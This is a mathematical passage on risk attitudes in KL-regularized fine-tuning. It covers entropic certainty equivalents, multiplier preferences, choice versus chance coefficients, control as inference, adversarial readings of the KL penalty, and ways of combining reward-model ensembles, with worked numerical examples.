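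For the fair coin that pays 0 or 10, with κ = −0.2, the adversary lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 12%, which reduces the mean payoff to 1.19. The new odds have a KL divergence of 0.33 nats from the original, and a penalty of 5 per nat adds 1.64. The certainty equivalent is the sum, 2.83.

The sign of κ therefore depends on who pays for the divergence: it is positive if the payer is trying to raise the reward and negative if the payer is an adversary. This rule explains why the KL penalty has opposite associations in two fields. In robust control, which designs controllers that still work when the model of the system is wrong, KL divergence limits an imaginary opponent and the resulting policy is cautious. In KL-regularized fine-tuning, the policy itself pays. (An adversary can also alter rewards instead of transitions, and an agent can have separate coefficients for its choices and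 for chance.)

The adversarial form gives a lower bound on the true mean reward when the model P is wrong. For κ < 0, the certainty equivalent is a minimum over all alternative distributions, so if the true distribution Q is within ε nats of P, the true mean reward is at least the certainty equivalent minus ε/|κ|. For example, if the coin pays 10 only 30% of the time, it is 0.08 nats from fair. The lower bound is then 2.83 − 0.41 = 2.42, and the true mean is 3. For κ > 0, the inequality reverses and the certainty equivalent gives only an upper bound, so an optimistic valuation doesn't guarantee a minimum mean reward if the model is wrong.

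Noorani and colleagues use the guarantee to bound the probability of a low total reward in an altered environment. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a risk-neutral agent trained on a pole of length 0.5 did significantly worse when the length varied between 0.2 and 0.8. Their risk-sensitive methods were more robust to such changes.

### Multiplier preferences in economics

Economists use the same mathematics to describe people who doubt their own models. In the multiplier preferences that Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001, a decision-maker has a best guess q about the probabilities but does not fully trust it, and values an option with uncertain utility u at

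min_p { E_p[u] + θ · KL(p‖q) }.

The parameter θ equals 1/|κ| and measures trust in the best guess. If θ is infinite, the decision-maker simply maximizes expected utility under q.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, proved in continuous time that this game and the risk-sensitive control problem have the same value and lead to the same decisions. An economist can describe the resulting behavior as greater risk aversion, as beliefs tilted toward bad outcomes, or as a contest with a malevolent opponent. The equivalence is useful because some versions are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret. In another version, the opponent faces a fixed limit on divergence instead of a penalty per nat, and θ is the Lagrange multiplier on that limit, which is why the preferences are called multiplier preferences.

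Distrust of a model is still a different attitude from dislike of risk. In QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, risk aversion concerns known probabilities, while uncertainty aversion concerns not knowing the probabilities. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) illustrates the difference with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people are indifferent between the colors in either urn, yet they would rather bet on the urn with the known mix.

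Suppose winning is worth 10 units of utility and losing 0, and that θ = 5. Someone with multiplier preferences values a bet on the known urn at 5, the average, because there is no model to doubt. If their best guess for the unknown urn is even odds, they value the same bet on it at 2.83. Someone with exponential utility at κ = −0.2 would value both bets at 2.83, so we could not tell these two people apart from their bets on the unknown urn alone.

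Strzalecki also identified the axioms behind the formula. In the broad class of variational preferences, an adversary chooses the probabilities subject to a penalty, which need not be a KL divergence. Savage's sure-thing principle, a standard axiom with no special connection to KL divergence, singles out multiplier preferences within this class. It requires that if two options have the same consequences in some event, the choice between them must not depend on what those consequences are.

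The result closely parallels the one for Bellman equations. Variational preferences keep their ranking when the same utility is added to every outcome, and the sure-thing principle makes each event's contribution independent of the others. Marthe and colleagues needed much the same two conditions, and in both cases only the exponential form (including its linear limit) meets them.

### What learning costs

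All these results assume that the agent or planner has a model of the environment. An agent that must learn the transition probabilities by trial does much worse while learning if it is strongly risk-averse or strongly risk-seeking. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They measured regret, which is how far the certainty equivalent of the agent's policy falls short of the best policy's, summed over all episodes. They gave two algorithms whose regret grows with the square root of the amount of experience, as in the risk-neutral case, but with a multiplier that is exponential in |κ| and H. They also proved that no algorithm with square-root growth can avoid an exponential multiplier. Changing the units would not remove the multiplier, because the certainty equivalent always lies between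 0 and H, just like the total reward.

Rare episodes can dominate the average of an exponential. Suppose a policy earns 20 over 20 steps, except that with probability exp(−20), about one in 485 million, it earns nothing. At κ = −1, this exception lowers the certainty equivalent by 0.69 but the mean by only 0.00000004. An agent learning from experience would need hundreds of millions of episodes to see the failure even once. A risk-seeking agent has the same difficulty with rare, very high rewards.

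The 2020 algorithms' guarantee was much worse than the lower limit because it included a factor of about exp(|κ|H²). *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removed that factor by analyzing the exponential of each value rather than the value itself. With H = 20 steps and |κ| = 0.1, the removed factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the remaining factor, (exp(|κ|H) − 1)/(|κ|H), is 3.2. At |κ| = 1, the remaining factor is 24 million.

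The ordinary form of the risk-sensitive Bellman equation is hard to learn from samples because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Taking exponentials of both sides removes the logarithm and the bias, but the resulting numbers can be too large or too small to work with. For a total reward of 100, exp(κR) is about 10⁴³ at κ = 1, which is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic, and about 10⁻⁴⁴ at κ = −1, which leaves almost no learning signal.

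Granados and Pacheco (2026) address this problem for neural networks in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*. In an actor-critic method, one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimated values. Their critic outputs the logarithm of the exponential value, so the network never has to represent the huge number. The update still contains an exponential factor, which they normalize across each batch of data and clip. They tested κ at −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1 on a simple balancing task. The stabilized critic produced an optimal policy at all four settings, while learning the exponential values directly did so at only one.

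The method also produced the intended attitudes to risk. In a pendulum task with random rewards on one side of the track, the agent sought out the noisy region at κ = 1 and avoided it at κ = −1. In three simulated robot tasks, risk-averse agents mostly stayed out of the noisy regions and earned more than agents trained with an earlier exponential method by Noorani and colleagues. The risk-averse agents' final returns were comparable to those of agents trained with a method that penalizes variance, and higher in the most complex task.

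Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their fixes may not stabilize training in every setting and that κ still needs tuning for each task. Clipping can also weaken the risk aversion that the criterion is meant to produce, because when κ is negative, the largest exponentials come from the worst outcomes, and clipping limits their influence.

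## The agent's own choices and the environment's chance

In classical risk-sensitive control, the risk coefficient applies to randomness in how the environment responds to an action (chance). The KL penalty in fine-tuning applies to randomness in what the agent does (choice). An agent can change the probabilities of its own actions, but once it has acted, it can't change the odds of what happens next. It may be optimistic about its choices and neutral or pessimistic about chance, so describing its attitude to risk takes two coefficients.

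### A Bellman equation with two coefficients

Let Q_t(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s at step t. With a choice coefficient κ_a and a chance coefficient κ_s, the Bellman equation becomes

V_t(s) = (1/κ_a) log E_{a∼π0}[exp(κ_a Q_t(s, a))]

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/κ_s) log E_{s′∼P}[exp(κ_s V_{t+1}(s′))]

The equation for V averages over actions drawn from the reference policy, and the equation for Q averages over next states drawn from the environment. Both averages are entropic certainty equivalents. Each approaches the maximum as its coefficient goes to +∞, the ordinary mean as it goes to zero, and the minimum as it goes to −∞.

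Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, proposed a more general version with a separate coefficient for every node of a decision tree. In backgammon, for example, the coefficient would be +∞ for the player's own moves, 0 for the dice and −∞ for the opponent's moves. Rosas and colleagues give the version with two coefficients. Bhole and colleagues derive an equivalent version by weighting the KL penalties on the policy and the transitions separately. Different settings of the coefficients reproduce several familiar methods.

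| Method | Choice coefficient κ_a | Chance coefficient κ_s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | +∞ | 0 |
| Risk-sensitive control | +∞ | Positive or negative |
| Robust control | +∞ | −∞ |
| KL-regularized control | 1/β | 0 |
| Conditioning on success | 1/β | 1/β |

(At κ_s = −∞ the agent plans for the worst next state that has any probability at all. Robust control usually restricts the adversary to a limited set of distributions.)

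KL-regularized control has κ_s = 0 because the environment's probabilities cancel out of the penalty. For one step, the log-ratio between the trained and reference behavior is

log [π(a|s) P(s′|s, a) / (π0(a|s) P(s′|s, a))] = log [π(a|s) / π0(a|s)].

The KL penalty applies only to changes in the agent's own choices. The agent cannot change the transition probabilities P, so the expected reward in the objective is an ordinary average over next states.

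Ortega and Braun suggest several meanings for a coefficient, of which the most useful for fine-tuning is how much control the agent has over a variable. A positive coefficient means that the agent can make good outcomes more likely but incurs a penalty for doing so, and zero means that it cannot change the odds. They also relate a positive coefficient to the number of samples an agent draws before keeping the best one, although their theorem connects the two only when that number is large. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) uses one KL term for acting and another for uncertainty about the model of the environment, with ordinary, Bayesian and robust planning as limiting cases.

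### Two gambles

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 3 or −2, with a mean of 0.5. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and β = 1, so κ_a = 1. The optimal policy depends on the chance coefficient as follows.

| Chance coefficient κ_s | Value of the toss | How often the policy tosses | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 79% | 0.61 |
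| 0 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.81 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 9% | 0.95 |

KL-regularized training corresponds to the middle row. The policy still tosses the coin 38% of the time because always taking the sure reward would incur a KL penalty of 0.69. It would choose a sure 0.5 equally often if that replaced the coin toss, so the 38% doesn't reflect a preference for risk.

The reference policy has a mean reward of 0.75 and incurs no penalty, so its J is 0.75. The chance-neutral policy raises J to 0.78. The policy with κ_s = 1 has a J of only 0.43, so optimism about the coin makes it worse than no training.

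Neutrality toward chance can look reckless when a disaster is possible. An action that yields a reward of 2 with probability 99.9% and −1,000 otherwise has a mean reward of 0.998, so at β = 1 the KL-regularized policy chooses it about as often as a sure 1. At κ_s = −1 the action is worth about −993 and the policy essentially never chooses it, while at κ_s = 1 the policy chooses it 73% of the time.

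If the disaster reduces the reward by 10,000 instead, the chance-neutral policy takes the action about once in 8,000 decisions. The policy with κ_s = 1 still takes it 73% of the time, because exp(−1,000) and exp(−10,000) are both practically zero. KL-regularized training therefore weights the size of a rare disaster in proportion to its probability. Changing β affects only how consistently the policy acts on this valuation.

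### Control as inference

Control as inference is a family of methods that plan by assuming success and inferring which actions probably led to it. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives a standard account, which extends the Bayesian reading of π* to many steps. The planner conditions on every step being optimal, which tilts the distribution over sequences of states and actions according to their total reward, with β = 1.

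The planner works backward, computing the probability of success from each state. The logarithms of these probabilities satisfy the two-coefficient equation with both coefficients equal to 1. In the coin example, this produces the policy that tosses 79% of the time.

Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's outcomes as well as those of the agent's choices. Given that the agent tossed the coin and succeeded, the probability that the coin gave a reward of 3 is 99.3%. The planner treats this as a reason to toss, even though the real coin is fair.

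Filtering has the same effect. Suppose the reference policy plays the coin example 10,000 times, and developers keep each record with probability exp(r − 3). This is the rejection procedure that samples from π* when the environment involves no chance. The developers can expect to keep all 2,500 wins, 677 of the 5,000 sure rewards and 17 of the 2,500 losses. Tosses make up 79% of the kept records, so a model that learns to imitate them will toss 79% of the time. The kept records have a mean reward of 2.55, but the model that imitates them will earn 0.61 on average.

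Levine warns that this approach can favor extremely risky actions if they have some chance of a high reward. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 with a probability of 1% and −100 otherwise has a mean reward of −98.9. With both coefficients at 1, its value is 5.39, and the policy selects it over a certain reward of 1 almost 99% of the time. Levine attributes the problem to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. Under this assumption, the agent would take the risky action and plan as if it could also make the high reward more likely.

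Levine's solution is to hold the dynamics fixed at the environment's real probabilities and find the policy whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the trajectories conditioned on success. This recovers the KL-regularized objective, and the equation for Q then contains the ordinary mean of the next state's value (κ_s = 0).

The resulting policy depends on the direction of the divergence. Bhole and colleagues show that minimizing KL(p_π‖p*), where p_π is the policy's distribution over trajectories and p* is the one conditioned on success, gives the chance-neutral policy. Minimizing KL(p*‖p_π) gives the policy with equal coefficients. Imitating filtered records fits the policy to samples from p*, so it minimizes KL(p*‖p_π).

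Repeated training widens the gap. Bhole and colleagues prove that if each round uses the latest policy as its new reference, every round improves an objective with no policy penalty. This objective is the ordinary expected reward for the chance-neutral method and a risk-seeking certainty equivalent for the method with equal coefficients. In the coin example, after ten rounds at β = 1, the chance-neutral policy tosses the coin 0.7% of the time, while the equal-coefficient policy tosses it in all but about two of every million decisions.

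But freezing the dynamics isn't always the right choice. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) specify a task by the probability that an event occurs, such as a robot reaching a goal, and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They note that conditioning on the event is optimistic about chance, and they provide a version with frozen dynamics for stochastic environments.

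With a reward of this kind, the optimism can be appropriate. Suppose one action leads to a state where the event has a 30% probability. Another leads, with even odds, to a state where the probability is 90% or one where it is 0.1%, which gives an overall probability of 45%. Conditioning on the event chooses the second action 60% of the time. The version with frozen dynamics is risk-neutral over the logarithm of the probability, which makes it risk-averse over the probability itself. It averages the two logarithms, so it treats the second action as equivalent to a certain 3% chance of the event and chooses it 9% of the time.

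### A continuous range of attitudes to chance

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, connect conditioning on success with frozen dynamics through a single parameter. They keep the dynamics fixed and replace the KL divergence from p* with a Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(p_π‖p*) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_{p_π}[(p_π/p*)^(α−1)],

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Their policy still has a choice coefficient of 1 (with β = 1), but its chance coefficient is 1 − α. The rows of the coin table correspond to α near 0, α = 1 and α = 2. Moving α therefore changes the agent's attitude to chance without changing how strongly it reweights its own actions.

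Ito and Kashima apply exponential utility to the total reward minus the log-probability penalty. They prove that in a deterministic environment the same policy is optimal for every α in the family, so risk aversion does not make the agent's policy less random there.

The derivation of the identity for max J helps explain this result. At the optimum, the penalty offsets the differences in reward between responses, so every response has the same penalized reward, β log Z. The agent's own randomness therefore adds no risk to the penalized reward.

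The order α matters when the environment is random. For the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, Ito and Kashima find that the mean of their optimal policy is the classical risk-sensitive control. In the one-step example from control theory, with noise of variance 0.5, the agent's controls are scattered around −0.67x when κ_s = −1 and around −0.50x when κ_s = 0.

Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, extend the equivalence to nonlinear systems in continuous time. As in the discrete case, an order α above 1 is risk-averse and an order below 1 is risk-seeking. Their theorem requires noise to enter the system through the same channels as the control. It also ties the cost of control to the noise and to α, so in this framework changing the attitude to risk also means changing the cost of control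 or the noise.

### Agents that control the transitions

A positive chance coefficient is a mistake when an agent has no influence over chance, but Todorov and Kappen studied problems in which the agent does have this influence. In the version by Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a KL penalty for departing from the free dynamics q, which describe what the system does without control. Written in terms of reward, the best attainable value is

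β log E_q[exp(R/β)],

where R is the total reward along a trajectory. This is the identity for max J with trajectories in place of responses. It holds in full because every random step is one that the agent can reweight. In the two-coefficient equation, κ_a and κ_s are both 1/β.

Kappen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tower of four blocks on a ring of positions. The free dynamics move a random block to a neighboring position or leave it in place, and the task is to rebuild the tower two positions away. The solution moves the first block left or right with equal probability because the two routes are equally good. Tilting the free dynamics is harmless here because they describe only moves the agent can make. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* likewise begins with deterministic environments such as mazes, where choosing an action is the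 same as choosing the next state.

Problems of this type are called linearly solvable. If z_t(s) = exp(V_t(s)/β), the Bellman equation becomes

z_t(s) = exp(r(s)/β) · E_{s′∼q}[z_{t+1}(s′)].

The equation contains no maximization and is linear in z. One can estimate z without backward planning by running the free dynamics many times and averaging the exponential of the total reward. Also, if the exponential of the final reward is a weighted sum of simpler ones, the optimal policy is a mixture of the policies for the simpler problems. Bhole and colleagues find that within their KL-regularized family, these properties require the two coefficients to be equal. An engineer who sets them equal to make computation easier also makes the agent optimistic about any chance events it can't control.

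Path integral control is the continuous-time version, in which the controller pushes on a system subject to normally distributed noise. Kappen and colleagues show that the KL penalty is then quadratic in the size of the push. The penalty is smallest in the directions where the noise is largest, because a push there is hardest to distinguish from noise. The controller cannot remove the noise at any instant, but by continuously adjusting its push it can give whole paths the distribution that the tilting formula requires.

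KL control relies on a strong assumption that the agent can choose transition probabilities freely. *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) points out that KL control implicitly makes a non-trivial assumption about the dynamics, and Ito and Kashima note that agents don't generally have full control over transitions. In *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) replaced the KL penalty with a wider family of divergences. They obtained linear equations for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents, but these agents still control the transitions.

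These differences explain why Kataoka and colleagues call standard KL control risk-neutral, while Bhole and colleagues call the case with equal coefficients risk-seeking. A controller is risk-neutral in the usual sense if it can steer the noise and minimizes its expected cost, including the cost of steering. The same formula describes a risk-seeking agent if the agent cannot control the noise.

### Which randomness language models control

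When a language model writes a response, its state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and its action is the next token. *From r to Q* (2024) and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describe the transition as deterministic, because the next state is the old text with the new token added. All the randomness in the response comes from sampling tokens, so it is all choice randomness.

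The chance coefficient has no effect within a single response, because each choice the agent makes fixes the next state. Assigning positive probability to any other state would make the KL divergence infinite, so neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic agent can do so. The identity for max J therefore holds in full, with κ = 1/β for the whole response.

The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so the prompt is still a matter of chance. The training objective averages J over prompts, and its maximum is the average of the prompts' separate certainty equivalents. If two prompts are equally common, a change that adds 2 to the value of one and subtracts 1 from the value of the other counts as an improvement, even if the second already had the lowest value of any prompt.

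Agents that use tools or talk with people face more randomness from their environment. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions remain deterministic if a tool adds no randomness, as with a calculator. Web searches with varying results, servers that sometimes fail and customers who may refuse an offer do add randomness. KL-regularized training is risk-neutral toward this randomness as long as the penalty covers only the tokens the agent writes.

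Applying the identity to complete transcripts in such cases overstates what the agent can achieve. In the coin example, the formula β log E0[exp(r/β)] gives 1.86 when averaged over both the agent's choices and the coin, but the best attainable J is 0.78. In general, the formula gives an upper bound on J, and the best attainable J equals this bound when chance has no effect on the outcome.

The difference between choice and chance also affects which situations an agent seeks out. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways. Each earns the reference policy a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the mean and variance are the same. The first approach fails when the reference makes an avoidable mistake, and the second fails when an outside service goes down at random.

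The agent favors variable rewards only when its own choices affect which reward it gets. At β = 1, the approach with the avoidable mistake is worth log(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e²) = 1.43, while the approach that depends on the service is worth its mean reward, 1. When either approach is paired with a third that has a sure reward of 1, and the reference policy picks each option in the pair half the time, the optimal policy chooses the approach with the avoidable mistake 61% of the time and the one that depends on the service 50% of the time.

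Maddison and colleagues make a similar point about learning. In a deterministic environment, an agent can repeat a successful trajectory exactly, so only the current policy makes a reward rare. They suggest that giving extra weight to high rewards may then help, even if the goal is to maximize the mean. In their experiments on Cliffworld, a grid navigation task, agents trained with higher risk coefficients reached a wider range of positions and eventually solved the task. No run with a coefficient of zero solved it, even with 64 agents. Their method optimizes an approximation to the certainty equivalent, so these results are evidence about exploration more than about the exact objective.

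Whether randomness counts as choice or chance can also depend on how developers build the training environment. Suppose the coin toss is a call to a simulated tool whose result depends on the exact wording of the request. If the simulator uses the same random seed in every episode, each wording always wins or always loses, and the policy can learn which wordings win. If half of the reference policy's wordings win, the optimal policy at β = 1 makes the call 79% of the time and has a mean reward of 2.55 in training. If the seed changes after deployment, the policy still makes the call just as often, but its mean reward falls to 0.61.

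## Errors and uncertainty in the reward

The calculations so far assume the reward is correct, but reward models make mistakes, and the KL penalty makes the policy cautious about some of them. Several papers prove that the policy with the highest J is also the best policy against an adversary who tampers with the reward. Other work starts from uncertainty in the reward model, which developers can average over, reward or penalize.

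### The KL penalty as an adversary

Suppose that an adversary sees the policy and then lowers the reward of each response y by Δ(y). A negative Δ raises the reward. The adversary must satisfy one constraint:

E0[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

Under this constraint, the weights q(y) = π0(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) add up to at most one. Because log u ≤ u − 1, the average of log(q/π) under π cannot exceed zero. Substituting log q = log π0 + Δ/β gives

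E_π[Δ] ≤ β · KL(π‖π0).

The adversary can therefore never reduce the policy's mean reward by more than the KL penalty. The two sides are equal when q = π, so the worst-case change is

Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π0(y)).

After this change, the policy's mean reward is J(π), so maximizing J selects the policy with the highest worst-case mean reward. In the example with three responses, at β = 1, the adversary acts as follows.

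| Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Adversary's change | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | +2.80 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.07 | +1.80 | 2.80 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.20 | 2.80 |

The adversary lowers the reward of the response that training made more common and raises the others, until all three have the same reward. A policy that always gives the best response has a worst case of 2.70, slightly below the optimal policy's 2.80. The reference policy's worst case is 0.90, the same as its ordinary mean, because its divergence from itself is zero and the adversary can't lower its mean reward.

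Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived this game for a single decision. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended it to many steps and to any concave objective. They stress that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward with no penalty applied. When the regularizer is a KL penalty, this is a weak claim, because the worst-case reward makes every choice equally good, so every policy is optimal for it. The stronger claim is that no other policy has a better worst case.

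The constraint on Δ comes from *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022). In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a grid earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the goal and raises the reward for moving toward the water.

### What the guarantee covers

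If the true reward is r − Δ for some Δ that satisfies the constraint, the policy's true mean reward is at least J(π). A larger β permits more changes. The adversary can lower the reward of a response with reference probability p by at most β log(1/p), which for the 5-point response is 2.30 at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 0.1.

However, the constraint excludes the errors that developers worry about most. If the adversary lowers one reward, it has to raise others. A reward model that overrates a single response and scores the rest correctly therefore violates the constraint, however small the error. Errors that average to zero under the reference also violate it, unless they are all zero, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

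For errors outside the set there is a weaker guarantee. Subtracting the constant β log E0[exp(Δ/β)] from Δ brings it back inside, so for every Δ

E_π[r − Δ] ≥ J(π) − β log E0[exp(Δ/β)].

Suppose the 5-point response is really worth 1. The lower bound falls from 2.80 to 0.95, and the optimal policy's true mean reward is 0.97, still better than the reference's 0.50. If the response is really worth −5, the lower bound is −4.90 and the policy's true mean reward is −4.45, while the reference's is −0.10. In this second case training has made the true mean reward much worse, which is consistent with the lower bound.

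The adversary's change also depends only on how far the policy has moved. Two responses with the same score and the same reference probability incur the same penalty, even if thousands of comparisons support one score and the other is extrapolation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore say in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not directly address reward model errors. They add that the preference data usually come from a policy other than the reference, so a policy can be close to the reference but far from the data. The penalty also applies when the reward model is confident and right, even though developers want the policy to move in that case.

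Researchers have disagreed about the set of rewards the adversary can choose from. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random actions instead of a penalty for leaving a reference. It also considers adversaries that alter the environment's transitions. In its two-action example, the rewards are 2 and 1, and the optimal policy takes the first action 73% of the time. The worst-case reward, r − log π, is 2.31 for both actions, so the adversary has raised both rewards even though it is meant to harm the agent.

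Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference. The two objectives differ only by a constant, log 2 in this example, so the optimal policy is the same. The adversary now lowers the first action's reward by 0.38 and raises the second's by 0.62, so the worst-case reward is 1.62 for both. Eysenbach and Levine argued from the entropy version that stronger regularization might make policies less robust. Because of the constant, it makes them more robust in the KL version.

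Even for a KL penalty, the set of possible reward errors isn't unique. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the other direction, starting with a set of errors and deriving the penalty that protects against them. Its set for KL regularization leads to the same worst case, but Brekelmans and colleagues show that it is smaller and has a different shape.

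There is little experimental support for the reward guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy training with standard training on four simulated control tasks. Both methods produced policies that earned high ordinary reward, but only the maximum-entropy policies did well under the worst-case reward. But that reward is r − log π, and its average is the objective that maximum-entropy training maximizes. The result therefore shows that the training worked, but is little evidence of robustness to reward errors that arise in practice.

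### Optimism and caution in the same objective

Both readings of J depend on the formula for its maximum, viewed as a function of the rewards,

F(r) = β log E0[exp(r/β)].

F is convex, so a wider spread of rewards raises the maximum in the risk-seeking reading. The adversary's constraint, F(Δ) ≤ 0, applies the same function to the changes in reward. Here convexity restricts the adversary, because a large reduction in one reward requires disproportionately large increases elsewhere. βKL is the convex conjugate of F, and each can be recovered from the other by a maximization.

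The apparent contradiction comes from comparing the maximum of J with two different mean rewards. In the example, the maximum is 1.90 above the reference policy's mean reward. This is the premium that a risk-seeking valuation adds for what the policy can gain by changing its choices. The maximum is also 1.78 below the optimal policy's mean reward, which is the discount for possible errors in how the reward model scores the changed choices.

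The adversarial and risk-seeking readings describe the same trained policy, so the policy is no more careful under the first reading than under the second. Lowering β increases the premium and shrinks the set of reward errors covered.

### Averaging over an uncertain reward

A reward model can also represent its uncertainty by giving each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. The simplest approach is to use the mean of this distribution, μ(y). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the reason in a proposition: mean reward is linear in the reward function, so only the average of the possible rewards affects a policy's expected reward. Averaging is therefore risk-neutral toward uncertainty about the reward, and a response worth either 0 or 10 with equal probability counts the same as one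 worth 5 for certain.

This neutrality holds only if each score is an average over what the reward might be. If the scores are instead raw scores with random errors, each error stays attached to its response. Because the policy chooses among responses, training treats the variation caused by errors like any other variation in score across responses, and moves the policy toward overrated responses.

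Suppose that under the reference the true rewards have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the reward model adds independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.5, and β = 0.5. Tilting raises the mean score by 2.5 but the mean true reward by only 2.0. The other 0.5 comes from favoring outputs that the reward model overrates. If the reward model first multiplies its scores (measured from their mean) by 0.8, they become the best estimates of the true rewards given the original scores. Tilting then raises the mean score and the mean true reward by the same amount, 1.6. Heavy-tailed errors can do much more damage than normal errors.

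### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* asks what single number should replace the reward when the reward model supplies a distribution p(r|x, y). It derives two answers:

r̃(x, y) = ±β log E_p[exp(±r/β)].

The plus sign comes from the Bayesian interpretation of fine-tuning, in which exp(r/β) is the probability that a response is "optimal". If r is uncertain, averaging this probability over p gives E_p[exp(r/β)], and r̃ is the reward that, if known for certain, would give the same probability.

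The minus sign comes from the adversary of robust control, which here changes the distribution of one response's reward and incurs a penalty of β per nat of divergence from p. This adversary differs from the one implicit in the KL penalty. Its effect depends on how uncertain the reward model is about that response, and is zero if the reward is known.

A common way to get a distribution is to train several reward models and treat their scores as equally likely. Suppose that for some response, eight members of such an ensemble give a score of 3 and two give −3. The mean is 1.8. At β = 1, the optimistic reward is

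log(0.8 · e³ + 0.2 · e⁻³) = 2.78,

and the pessimistic reward is

−log(0.8 · e⁻³ + 0.2 · e³) = −1.40.

To produce the pessimistic value, the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenters from 20% to 99%.

The choice among the mean, optimistic and pessimistic rewards can change which response the policy gives more often. Suppose all ten members give a second response a score of 1, and the reference policy gives the two responses equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the disputed response 69% of the time with the mean reward, 86% with the optimistic reward and 8% with the pessimistic one.

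Each member's score r_i would multiply the response's reference probability by a weight exp(r_i/β). The optimistic reward uses the arithmetic mean of these weights, the average score uses their geometric mean, and the pessimistic reward uses their harmonic mean. At β = 1, the three means are 16.1, 6.0 and 0.25.

A Bayesian who wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean of the uncertain reward. *A Unifying Lens* instead describes the optimistic version as Bayesian-optimal, given the likelihood exp(r/β) and no concern for robustness. The optimism comes from conditioning on the response being optimal, which makes it 99.9% likely that the eight favorable members are right. This treats the policy as if it could choose which reward model is correct, when it can choose only the response. Control as inference makes the same mistake with the coin toss.

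### Three rules for combining an ensemble

The pessimistic formula includes three rules that researchers were already using. As β goes to infinity, it approaches the mean of the ensemble. As β goes to zero, it approaches the lowest score, which gives worst-case optimization. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula is exactly

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β),

a variance penalty with weight λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions the variance penalty is an approximation, and the disputed response shows how badly it can fail. Its variance is 5.76.

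| β | Optimistic reward | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 2.78 | −1.40 | −1.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.89 | −2.20 | −3.96 |
| 0.1 | 2.98 | −2.84 | −27.00 |

At β = 0.5 the variance formula gives a reward lower than every member's score. No weighting of the ten scores could justify this, as *A Unifying Lens* notes about a similar ensemble. At larger β the formula isn't pessimistic enough, because it ignores how far the dissenters lie below the mean.

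The paper still recommends the variance formula as the default for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and with few members it tends to give less pessimism than the full distribution would. The variance estimate is also poor, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. Replacing any variance-formula result below the lowest score with that score would at least remove the impossible values.

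Taking the lowest score also causes a problem specific to rewards learned from human comparisons, which don't determine the reward's zero point. Two reward models can agree on every comparison while one scores every response six points lower. The minimum then always comes from the lower-scoring model, so the ensemble reduces to that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a small term to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

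### What ensembles did in experiments

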